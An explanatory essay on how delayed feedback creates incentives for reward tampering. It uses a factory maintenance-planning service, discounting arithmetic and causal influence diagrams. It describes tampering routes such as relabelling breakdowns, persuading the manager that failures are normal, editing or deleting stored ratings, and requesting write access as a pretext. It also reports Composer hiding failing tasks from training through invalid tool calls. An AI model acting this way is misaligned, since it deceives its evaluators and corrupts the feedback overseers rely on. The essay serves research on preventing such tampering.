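# Reward tampering incentives created by delayed feedback

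## Delayed feedback and the three things an agent can influence

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Reward tampering means raising that reward by inappropriately influencing the process that produces it, instead of by doing the intended task. A delay between the action and the reward creates more opportunities for this. When people score a system's work weeks later, its actions and their side effects have weeks to affect the person who gives the score, the records that person consults, and the software that sends the score back to training. A system whose training favours high scores can gain by influencing any of these, regardless of the work's quality.

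An AI service might write maintenance plans for a factory, setting out which machines the mechanics will stop, inspect and repair, and when. The plant manager waits several weeks, reads the log of breakdowns and rates the plan from 1 to 5. The developer then trains the service on the rating. While the manager waits, the service keeps running. It answers the mechanics' questions, orders parts and has an account on the factory's computer system.

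### How a late reward reaches an early action

In reinforcement learning terms, the service is the agent and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which describes the current situation (for example, the age of the machines and the latest sensor readings). The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that were followed by high reward more likely.

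Many tasks break up into episodes, such as single games of chess, and the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over an episode. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead counts for γ^(k−1) of its face value. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight; with γ at 0.9 it keeps about 0.003%. At γ = 0 the agent is "myopic" and only the next reward matters. So a designer who wants a late reward to shape early actions has to give it weight, and the same weight makes it worth influencing. The factor counts steps, though, and steps need not be fixed stretches of real time. If the developer attaches the manager's rating directly to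 the plan, as the reward for a single step, six weeks of waiting cost the rating no weight at all.

A late reward also makes it hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit, a problem called credit assignment. A chess player may win because of a move thirty turns before the end. The problem is severe for today's language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns with a single reward at the end. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Some common methods give every token in an episode the same credit, so when an episode fails, a single wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

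That crudeness matters for tampering. Suppose an agent spends sixty turns on honest work and one turn flattering the person who will grade it, then receives a high grade. This kind of update reinforces the agent's behavior in all sixty-one turns, without distinguishing reward earned through the work from reward gained by persuading the grader.

### Why designers wait at all

Some consequences show only later. On the day of delivery a maintenance plan is a document, and one that skips the bearings looks cheaper and tidier than one that replaces them, right up until the bearings seize. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the point for AI advice in general. The value of advice lies in what happens when people act on it, so a person who rates it on the spot is really rating a forecast, and the advice can distort the forecast. One shopping assistant that they trained on immediate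 ratings falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required. (Researchers disagree about how far judging after the consequences cures this.)

In an older argument, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, never for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game. Early rewards are usually attached to stand-ins for the goal, which is itself reached only later.

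Commercial training seems to be heading the same way. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Feedback arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expected this delay to grow with longer background tasks, as users would return every few hours or less often. They also expected the feedback to be "crisper", because the user would be evaluating a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

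### Tampering and the wider class of reward hacking

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the usual version of this the secure feedback assumption, under which the reward that the agent observes always matches the true one. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated game in which the player cannot tamper with the score, but poor when the feedback comes from a plant manager who works in the same building as the machines and reads the service's messages every morning. The manager's true feedback is what they would say with accurate information and without manipulation. The observed feedback is the number the agent receives in training, and tampering makes it differ from the true feedback.

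*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that best suits delayed feedback. The reward process includes the program that computes the reward, the means of collecting data for that program, and any way for the user to update it. An agent tampers with reward when it inappropriately influences this process. Reward hacking is a broader term that covers unintended reward gained for any reason.

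Suppose the factory plan takes the ten oldest machines out of service. Machines that never run never break down, so the log is short but accurate. The manager, who had agreed to rate on breakdowns alone, gives the plan a 5 even though the factory's output falls. This is reward hacking without tampering, and the remedy is a rating rule that also counts output. A better rule does little good if the numbers going into it are false. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction. Improving the reward model (a learned program that supplies the reward) can in principle solve what the paper calls reward gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model.

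Recent papers use these terms less consistently, so anyone comparing their results should check what each one counts. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reward hacking is any effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) first list reward tampering among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking, but later use it more narrowly, grouping it with rewritten tests and exploits of logs. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) limit tampering to direct changes to the mechanism that computes the reward, such as replacing a checking function with one that always passes. They put altering a test's time limit and telling users what they want to hear in two other categories. Misleading the plant manager would not be tampering under their definition. It is under the definition of Everitt and colleagues, and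 leaving it out would be odd when the service and the manager are in contact for weeks.

The word "inappropriate" matters here because every good maintenance plan is supposed to influence the breakdown log. Kumar and colleagues admit that tampering is hard to define precisely, and that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively interferes with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep the mechanism working. In practice, the designer has to write down beforehand which influences are acceptable. Fewer log entries are acceptable if the mechanics repaired the machines, but not if somebody changed what counts as a breakdown.

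### Four moments and three routes

For bookkeeping, put four moments on a calendar.

- **Day 0, the action.** The service delivers its plan.
- **Day 28, the last measurement of the outcome.** The breakdown log closes.
- **Day 35, the judgement.** The manager reads the log and rates the plan.
- **Day 42, the use of the judgement.** A training update changes the policy in the light of the rating.

The feedback delay lasts the whole 42 days. An attempt to influence the reward works only if it takes effect before its target becomes final, and the targets become final at different times.

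| Route | Open from day 0 until | An honest way to a high rating | A tampering way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome: the breakdown log | the last measurement, day 28 | Have the mechanics replace worn bearings before they fail | Relabel unplanned stops as "scheduled inspections", so that they never enter the log |
| Evaluator: the plant manager | the judgement, day 35 | Explain accurately what the plan prevented and what it missed | Persuade the manager that ten breakdowns a month is normal for such machines, when it is not |
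| Feedback channel: the form, the database and the data pipeline | the training update, day 42 | Report a form that failed to save, whatever score was on it | Change a stored 2 to a 5, or delete the low ratings |

Up to day 28, the service can influence the log, the manager and the channel. During the following week the log is closed, but the service can still influence the other two. After day 35 the manager's opinion no longer matters, and the service can gain only by changing the stored rating.

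Two complications are easy to miss when filling in such a calendar for a real system. First, an effect must occur by the deadline, but the agent need not be running at the time. A plan delivered on day 0 could include an instruction to raise the threshold on the vibration alarms, which would leave fewer entries in the log even if the developer switched the service off that afternoon. Second, the official dates can be wrong. If somebody can still edit the log on day 30, it did not close on day 28, and the measurement route stays open until the manager reads the log. Similarly, a rating is not final on day 35 if the manager may revise it until the training run.

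Kumar and colleagues offer thought experiments that fit the measurement and evaluator routes, and a simulation that fits the channel route. For measurement, they imagine an AI that runs an economy and is rewarded according to official statistics. It influences survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not. They also imagine a trading firm whose AI subtly alters the calculation of net profit. Regularly selling off all the assets would expose the error but is too expensive, so the firm finds out only after losing a large amount of value. For the evaluator, they describe a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because the resulting preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. In the simulation, the distance between two blocks in a room stores the reward. An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried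 them off, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect.

Composer, a model in Cursor's live product, issues a tool call when it needs to read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the negative rewards for those tasks out of training. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer's behavior clearly shows influence on the channel, but it is weak evidence about delay as such, because feedback came within the hour and the invalid call was part of the action itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit each "seam" in their system, from data collection to reward logic; a longer delay leaves those seams exposed for longer.

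A reviewer can therefore learn rather little from the length of the delay alone. Suppose the manager rates the plan on day 1, from reading it, before any mechanic starts work, and the training update still comes on day 42. The feedback delay is still six weeks, but no log entry goes into the rating, and nothing the manager later comes to believe can change it. From day 1 onward the agent can influence only the channel, and protecting one stored number is an ordinary computer security problem that can be handled by keeping a signed copy where the service has no access. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) rely on the same ordering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, where a supervisor scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Even a proposal to tamper then gets an uncorrupted score, because the tampering has not happened yet.

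Early judgement also has weaknesses. The manager has to read the plan to rate it, so a persuasive plan can get a 5 on day 1 even if it isn't good. Earlier plans may have shaped what the manager expects. In Sutton and Barto's scheme, each episode begins independently of how the last one ended, but this is hardly true of a factory where the same person rates every plan. On day 1 the manager can also only guess whether the bearings will hold.

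## Working out how long the incentive lasts

The factory's developer would probably call each maintenance plan one episode, since it is one document with one rating. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls this kind of unit an "intuitive episode": a natural-seeming stretch of activity, such as a chatbot's conversation with a user, that someone picks and gives a reward at the end of. Calling something an episode doesn't change what training rewards. Carlsmith uses a separate term, the "incentivized episode", for the period after an action in which the action's consequences can causally affect the training updates.

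The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run. If training starts on January 1 and ends on July 1, the episode cannot exceed six months, because no update in that run responds to anything that happens more than six months after an action. The episode can be far shorter. When a program scores each answer within a second and nobody revisits the score, what happens a minute later does not affect training on that answer.

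Late feedback lengthens the incentivized episode, however the designer defines an episode. The service may write its plan in two minutes, but if the update comes on day 42, anything the plan causes before then can count if it affects the rating. Revising old scores lengthens the episode further. If the developer trains on a provisional rating on day 2, then applies a correction six months later when the output figures arrive, the incentivized episode lasts six months despite the early first rating.

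Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, defines an episode differently, as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. A reviewer needs both definitions. If the manager's rating trains only the plan, a single action has a reach of 42 days. If the rating also trains the service's replies to mechanics and its orders for parts, six weeks of actions share one reward, and the service can look for a chance to tamper every day instead of having to build any tampering into the plan on day 0. Redwood Research extends this reasoning to much larger risks, arguing that an AI rewarded after one small job has little room for a drastic scheme, while one whose whole deployment counts as a single episode has a lot more.

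### Forecasts, and an objection to the concept

Training can also respond to predicted consequences that have not happened yet. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who is extremely good at predicting how many gold coins an action will bring in. The action comes at time 1, the prediction at time 2, the update at time 3 and the coins at time 5. If the prediction is perfect, the update is identical to one made after the coins arrive. Carlsmith restricts the incentivized episode to ordinary cause and effect, so these later coins fall outside it. But Carlsmith points out that, with accurate forecasts, training on quite short incentivized episodes could produce a system that plans far ahead.

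Later changes to the log can't affect a rating based on a forecast, like the manager's on day 1. But a forecast can still reward tampering if it predicts ratings that tampering can affect. Suppose the developer trains a program to predict the manager's day-35 ratings from the text of each plan. If earlier plans that raised the alarm thresholds got high ratings, an accurate program will give the next such plan a high score on day 1, because it has learned to predict successful tampering.

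A commenter on Carlsmith's text called the concept of an "incentivized episode" confused. Carlsmith had written that we can know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure a model to care about consequences beyond the episode. The commenter replied that designers could reward a model, within minutes, for behavior that suggests concern about next year. With good enough tools for reading the model's internals, they could reward the internal patterns that make up such concern. Training would then push the model to care about next year, though by definition not directly. The commenter thought directness didn't matter, since anyone who keeps x small also keeps x² small. The commenter proposed the name "incentivizing episode" because designers know which events supply the incentive but not what the model will come to care about as a result.

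I'd-know-it-by-definition claims about a model's goals do not survive this objection, and Carlsmith concedes much of the ground. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. The calendar does survive. A designer who asks when a changed log entry can no longer raise the score is asking about causes, which is what the incentivized episode tracks. (Whether models do learn to pursue what their grader rewards, which OpenAI's alignment blog calls reward-seeking, is a separate empirical matter.)

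### When training reaches into the next episode

The manager will rate next month's plan too. If the service persuades the manager this month that ten breakdowns are normal, later ratings also rise, and it is unclear whether training rewards the service for that. In Carlsmith's version of the problem, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even though the designer calls each day an episode.

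Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a version of this test with very simple agents. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 now and adds 1 to its reward at the next step:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |

A steady cooperator therefore gets 0 per step and a steady defector gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 so that only the current reward was supposed to matter, which means the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows that the learner has picked up an incentive the designer meant to hide from it. In the factory example, the equivalent failure would be a service that accepts a slightly lower rating this month to make the manager more generous next month.

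Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the test by defecting. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of an action according to the reward that followed it. Yesterday's cooperation adds the same amount to today's reward whichever action the agent takes, so on average it favors neither action, while defecting always earns 1/2 more. Carlsmith wondered whether agents that land in good days might still get stronger reinforcement for whatever brought them there. With REINFORCE they do not, on average, because a good day enlarges the updates for both actions and the increases cancel.

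The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The individual learners still had a discount factor of 0, but with large populations and short intervals between replacements, they often learned to cooperate. One reason is that the outer selection step can evaluate learners over a longer period than their own updates do. This doesn't fully explain the result, because cooperation also appeared when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so its current reward tends to be high.

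The same correlation affected Q-learning agents even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs the agents went on cooperating most of the time, and these failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the agents started from a hard-coded cooperative state with one artificial memory of defection going badly, and without that kind of start they always learned to defect. The runs therefore prove that the failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

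The population result is the most worrying in practice because developers can easily create outer loops by accident. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 stamp-collecting AIs that are updated by gradient descent every 10 days. Every 50 days, the 50 best performers overwrite the 50 worst, which favors AIs that maximize stamps over all the days. A developer who runs ten versions of the maintenance service and keeps the one with the best ratings over a year has also created an outer loop. Carlsmith expects informal selection by researchers to be weak compared with gradient descent, which seems right for a handful of versions.

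Incentives can also carry over between episodes in less visible ways. Language models generate text one token at a time, and according to Carlsmith, the usual architecture gives them an incentive during training to do work at one token that helps with later ones, so it would be a mistake to treat each token as an episode.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most settings, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures. It did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training improved accuracy and shifted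 users faster in that simulation, and swapping did not significantly change the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that setting because the copies diverge and come to need different behavior.

Rotating services between factories would have the same limitation. It also would not prevent tampering within a single plan. If the first service's plan raises the alarm thresholds and that service still receives the rating on day 42, it benefits from the tampering even if it moved to another factory on day 1.

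### Longer horizons and influence on people

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. Shortening it is an obvious possible fix, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a shorter horizon can either increase or reduce the AI's influence on people. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their "cognitive state", the preferences, beliefs and emotions behind their judgements, and the AI's actions can change that state.

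A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. If it takes ten steps to persuade someone, an agent trained over five steps cannot complete the attempt during training.

A longer horizon also gives a system time to make up for the reward it loses at first by influencing a user. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first step and scores it −100, but then he comes to like the material and scores each further step +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing him yields a net gain only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average long-run reward after the change exceeds the best achievable average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes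 the change, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain keeps growing.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can take in the later harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement at first but later erodes the user's trust. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops choosing it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

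Some influence therefore increases total reward only at intermediate horizons. One of their constructed cases gives a reward of 1 per step for leaving the person alone. Influencing the person gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. At a horizon of one step, the influence cannot take hold. At four steps, it totals −3, against 4 for leaving the person alone. Extending these sums shows that influence pulls ahead at six steps (10 against 6) and falls behind again at sixteen (15 against 16).

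These results don't carry over directly to feedback delay. The horizon sets how many later rewards count, while the delay sets how long the agent must wait for one of them. A longer delay gives the service more time to influence the manager, but it also gives the manager more time to visit another factory and learn that ten breakdowns a month is far from normal. Whether the score uses a person's earlier or later judgement may matter more than the horizon or the delay. Carroll and colleagues show that if only Bob's final opinion sets the score, the agent has an incentive to convert him even at a horizon of one step. A late rating is roughly similar, since it reflects the manager's opinion on day 35, after five weeks of contact with the service.

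### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose honest work earns the service a rating of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and successful tampering raises this to 1.0. Each day of delay brings a 2% chance of an opening, such as an unlocked database. If the service looks for an opening, the developer penalizes it by 0.1 on day 0 for the extra computing time, whether or not an opening turns up.

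The chance of no opening in d days is 0.98^d, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^d. Tampering adds 0.4 when it succeeds. Trying pays when

0.4 × (1 − 0.98^d) > 0.1

which means that 0.98^d must fall below 0.75. This first happens on day 15. Without discounting, every delay from then on gives the service a reason to try, and the reason grows with the wait.

Now apply a discount of 0.99 per day to the rating. The condition becomes

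0.99^d × 0.4 × (1 − 0.98^d) > 0.1

and it holds from day 18 to day 130. Before day 18 an opening is too unlikely. After day 130 an opening is almost certain to have come up, but the distant rating has lost too much weight to repay the cost. The net gain peaks at about 0.054 around day 55.

| Delay in days | Chance of an opening | Net gain from trying, no discount | Net gain from trying, 0.99 per day | Honest rating, 0.99 per day |
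|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13% | −0.047 | −0.051 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 26% | +0.005 | −0.010 | 0.52 |
| 42 | 57% | +0.129 | +0.050 | 0.39 |
| 90 | 84% | +0.235 | +0.036 | 0.24 |
| 180 | 97% | +0.289 | −0.036 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how much discounting reduces the value of honest work. By day 130, an honest rating of 0.6 is worth only 0.16 to the service. Good work usually takes effort, so discounting can remove the incentive to do it. Suppose planning carefully lowers the service's reward by 0.1 on day 0 and raises the honest rating from 0.3 to 0.6. Without a discount, careful planning is worthwhile at any delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, it stops being worthwhile after day 109, three weeks before tampering does. A designer who chose a six-month delay and relied on the discount would remove the incentive to plan carefully along with the incentive to tamper.

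At a harsher discount of 0.98 per day, tampering is not worth trying at any delay. The expected gain is 0.4 × 0.98^d × (1 − 0.98^d). A number multiplied by one minus itself never exceeds 1/4, so this gain never exceeds 0.1, too little to justify an attempt. The honest rating at 42 days is worth 0.26 at this discount.

### Which assumptions drive the dates

The upper limit of 130 days depends entirely on when the service takes the 0.1 loss from tampering. If the 0.1 comes off the rating at the end, the discount shrinks the loss and the gain alike, and tampering is worthwhile from day 15 onward with no upper limit. If the service can wait for an opportunity to tamper and take the loss only then, trying is worthwhile from day 1, because it gives up 0.1 to gain 0.4. A patient agent that already uses the factory's computer system for its ordinary work may well be able to wait like this.

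The daily chance of an opening matters almost as much. At 5%, the undiscounted threshold moves from day 15 to day 6, and at 1% it moves to day 29. With a 1% chance and a discount factor of 0.99, trying is never worthwhile. Nobody will know the daily chance precisely for a real system, and it may change over time. For example, a software update on day 10 could create an opening or remove the last one.

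The illustration also leaves out detection. If the manager discovers the tampering 15% of the time and gives a rating of 0, the average tampered rating drops to 0.85 and the undiscounted threshold moves to day 26. At a detection rate of 30%, attempting to tamper never yields more reward than honest work. Raising the detection rate is a better way to reduce the incentive than changing the discount, because it leaves the reward for honest work at 0.6.

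If the late rating is the reward for a single step, the discount has no effect, and the threshold is day 15 even if the training code contains a discount of 0.99. The calculation shows when tampering would increase reward, but the service won't necessarily learn to tamper. Training can directly reinforce only behavior that occurs, so a service that never encounters an opportunity to tamper during training gets no direct reward for doing so.

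In these formulas, d stands for both the wait for the reward, used in the discount, and the number of days a route stays open, used in the chance of an opening. The illustration sets the two equal, but a designer can separate them. If the developer locks away a day-1 rating the same evening, the service has one day to find an opening, and its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008, against a cost of 0.1.

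## Drawing the causal diagram of a delayed evaluation

The calendar shows when each route to a higher rating closes, but the designer has to identify the routes first and can easily miss one. A causal influence diagram is a more systematic way to find these routes. It shows the variables that matter to a decision, with an arrow wherever one of them can affect another. The method combines influence diagrams, a tool from decision analysis, with the causal graphs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Researchers have applied this family of models to several AI safety problems, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among them.

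### Nodes, arrows and paths

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a square is a decision node, which stands for something the agent chooses. A diamond is a utility node, such as a reward, and the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of the diamonds. A circle is a chance node, which stands for anything else, such as the weather, the condition of a machine or a manager's opinion.

A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the first variable can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the first variable when it decides. The agent's policy can depend only on variables with such links to the decision. Arrows may not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment that matters. For example, the manager's standards on day 1 and on day 35 are two circles.

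The arrows have no numbers attached, so to calculate anything, the designer also has to specify numerically how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. With those numbers and a policy for the agent, the model gives a probability for every combination of outcomes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains this in its short introduction to the method.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect the students' test results, which are the lecturer's utility. Illness also affects attendance. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards, such as "online → attendance → test results". No directed path leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer cannot make students healthier by choosing whether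 to put the lecture online, even though the lecturer would benefit if they were healthier.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence that variable and thereby raise its reward. Carey and colleagues wanted a definition that requires both conditions because an older one gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when the program had no way to do so. In a causal diagram, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

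The exact definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the total reward, X the variable in question, and X′ the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen differently. U(X′) is the reward that results when X takes the value X′ while everything else still responds to the agent's actual choice. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the agent can face some situation in which some alternative choice gives

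E[U(X′)] ≠ E[U]

Suppose the highest-scoring maintenance plan raises the alarm thresholds, so the log records three breakdowns and the manager gives a 5. If we replace that log with the one an honest plan would have produced, which records nine breakdowns, and change nothing else, the manager gives a 3. Because the rating changes, the service has an incentive to influence the log. If the manager never looks at output figures, replacing them in the same way leaves the rating at 5, so the service has no incentive to influence output.

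*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that the graphical test for this kind of incentive is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that without a path, no choice of numbers produces an incentive. Completeness means that with a path, at least one choice of numbers does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the same point about intention, a closely related concept. Given a suitable graph, one can always choose numbers that make the agent's utility depend entirely on the variable in question. The arrow from log to rating shows only what is possible, so it is correct even if a real manager ignores the log completely. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present.

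Everitt and colleagues add that when a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, if a vibration sensor's readings affect only the service's next decision, the service may gain from having the sensor repaired but not from falsifying its readings.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

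In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the first action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂ and also leads to the state S₃ and its reward. Every path from the action to a reward runs through the state of the world. Tampering doesn't appear in this diagram because the program that computes the reward is held fixed.

Everitt and colleagues therefore give the program a node of its own. They distinguish the implemented reward function Θₜ, which is the one running at time t, from the intended reward function Θ*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind. The agent observes the reward

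Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

whereas the designer would like it to receive

R*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

The next implemented reward function, Θₜ₊₁, depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action. Users need a way to correct a faulty reward function, and this dependence provides one. It also creates the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, through which the agent can raise its reward by changing how the program scores the world.

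Claim 1 in the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. A diagram can show only that such a goal is possible. Everitt and colleagues mention an exception in which the function already gives every state the maximum reward, so the agent has nothing to gain from tampering.

Users assume that the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold, for instance that the agent doesn't interfere with the code or the training feedback. Reward-function tampering means influencing the function by making one of these conditions fail. Other influences on the function don't count as tampering. An observer who sees only states, actions and rewards can't identify tampering, because the designer first has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and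 what the conditions are.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the reward at each step:

reward = diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area + rock parameter × rocks in the goal area

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward parameters for both start with the wrong signs. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile, and the agent flips the parameter's sign by stepping on it. The agent must not avoid the user or visit the parameter tiles.

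An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. Delivering only the diamond under the correct parameters would earn 1 on both counts. (An agent that scores its plans with the reward function it has now, instead of the one it will have later, behaves differently.)

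An agent can also falsify the information that goes into the reward function without changing the function itself, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. The reward function receives only an observation of the state, and another variable describes how that observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, since a camera's view changes whenever the agent turns its head. Tampering means pushing the relationship outside its intended range. In the gridworld version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its field of view, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and then walking to the goal area.

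*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on an older gridworld of this type, Tomato Watering, where an agent can make every tomato look watered by stepping on a bucket tile. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden reward, which measures the intended task, of only 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploiting the observation, but the prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so the model may have ended up on the tile without looking for a way to cheat.

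When an agent and its reward function share an observation, this sort of tampering also deprives the agent of accurate information. Everitt and colleagues note that this drawback disappears when the two use different observations. Late evaluation often has that structure. The service plans from live sensor readings, while the manager reads the log, so a false log doesn't make the service's own work harder.

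The factory's three routes fit these two formal types, though influencing the manager can be either one. Relabelling a breakdown is input tampering. Changing a stored rating from 2 to 5 is reward-function tampering, which includes changing the function's output or the feedback that trains it. The manager turns a log into a rating, much like a reward function, so persuading the manager that ten breakdowns a month is normal changes the function. Falsely telling the manager that the log counts each breakdown twice corrupts the input without changing the manager's standards.

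### A rating on day 1

To draw the factory's diagram, start with the simple case. The manager reads the plan on day 1 and rates it, and the developer trains on the rating that evening. The plan is a square and the reward a diamond. Two chains of arrows leave the plan:

plan → manager's judgement → stored rating → reward

plan → condition of the machines → breakdown log

With an immediate rating, the lower chain never reaches the reward. By the graphical test, the service can then have no instrumental goal to change the log, even if anyone in the building can edit it. Nor can it have an instrumental goal to keep the machines running, which would be the honest way to earn reward.

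The judgement and the stored rating both lie on the upper path, so the test allows an incentive on each. This result alone isn't a reason for concern, because the test doesn't distinguish proper influence from tampering. The incentive on the stored rating would remain even if the database were perfectly secure.

To make tampering visible, the designer has to draw the improper influence separately, as Everitt and colleagues did when they gave the reward function its own node. For the database, this is an arrow that goes straight from the plan to the stored rating and bypasses the judgement. For the manager, it is a new circle, the manager's standards, with an arrow to the judgement. A persuasive plan can shift those standards while the manager reads it, so this path exists even on day 1:

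plan → manager's standards → judgement → stored rating → reward

### A rating on day 35

Now let the manager wait for the log. This adds one arrow, from the breakdown log to the judgement, and it connects the whole lower chain to the reward:

plan → condition of the machines → log → judgement → stored rating → reward

The developer introduced the delay to get this path. But the log also depends on the recording rules, such as the alarm thresholds and the definition of a breakdown, and a plan can change those too:

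plan → recording rules → log → judgement → stored rating → reward

The circle for day 35 replaces the one for day 1 on the path through the manager's standards. The direct path to the stored rating now stays open until day 42, so a plan could include deleting low ratings on day 40 under the guise of a database clean-up.

The plan is the only decision in the diagram so far, but the service keeps running after it makes the plan, so the diagram needs a second square for its later actions. Arrows go from this square to the machines (the service orders parts), the recording rules (it can relabel stops), the manager's standards (it sends messages) and the stored rating (it has an account on the computer system). Information links run into the square from the sensor readings and the mechanics' messages, and from the log if the service can read it.

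The second square also gives the plan a new use, which is to make later relabelling possible. For example, the plan might include a request for write access to the log "for scheduling purposes". The permission does nothing by itself, but it allows the labels to be changed later. The designer can show this by adding a circle for permissions, with an arrow from the plan to the circle and another from the circle to the recording rules.

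The single-decision theorem doesn't apply directly to a diagram with two decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. An analyst can hold every decision but one to a fixed policy and test the remaining one. This suits the factory if the rating trains only the plan, and Farquhar and colleagues use it in the MONA paper to show that myopic training gives an action no incentive to influence later states. The drawback is that the other policies may adapt. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, which suits a rating that trains the plan and the later actions together. The result then doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to, which a reviewer working from a calendar needs to know.

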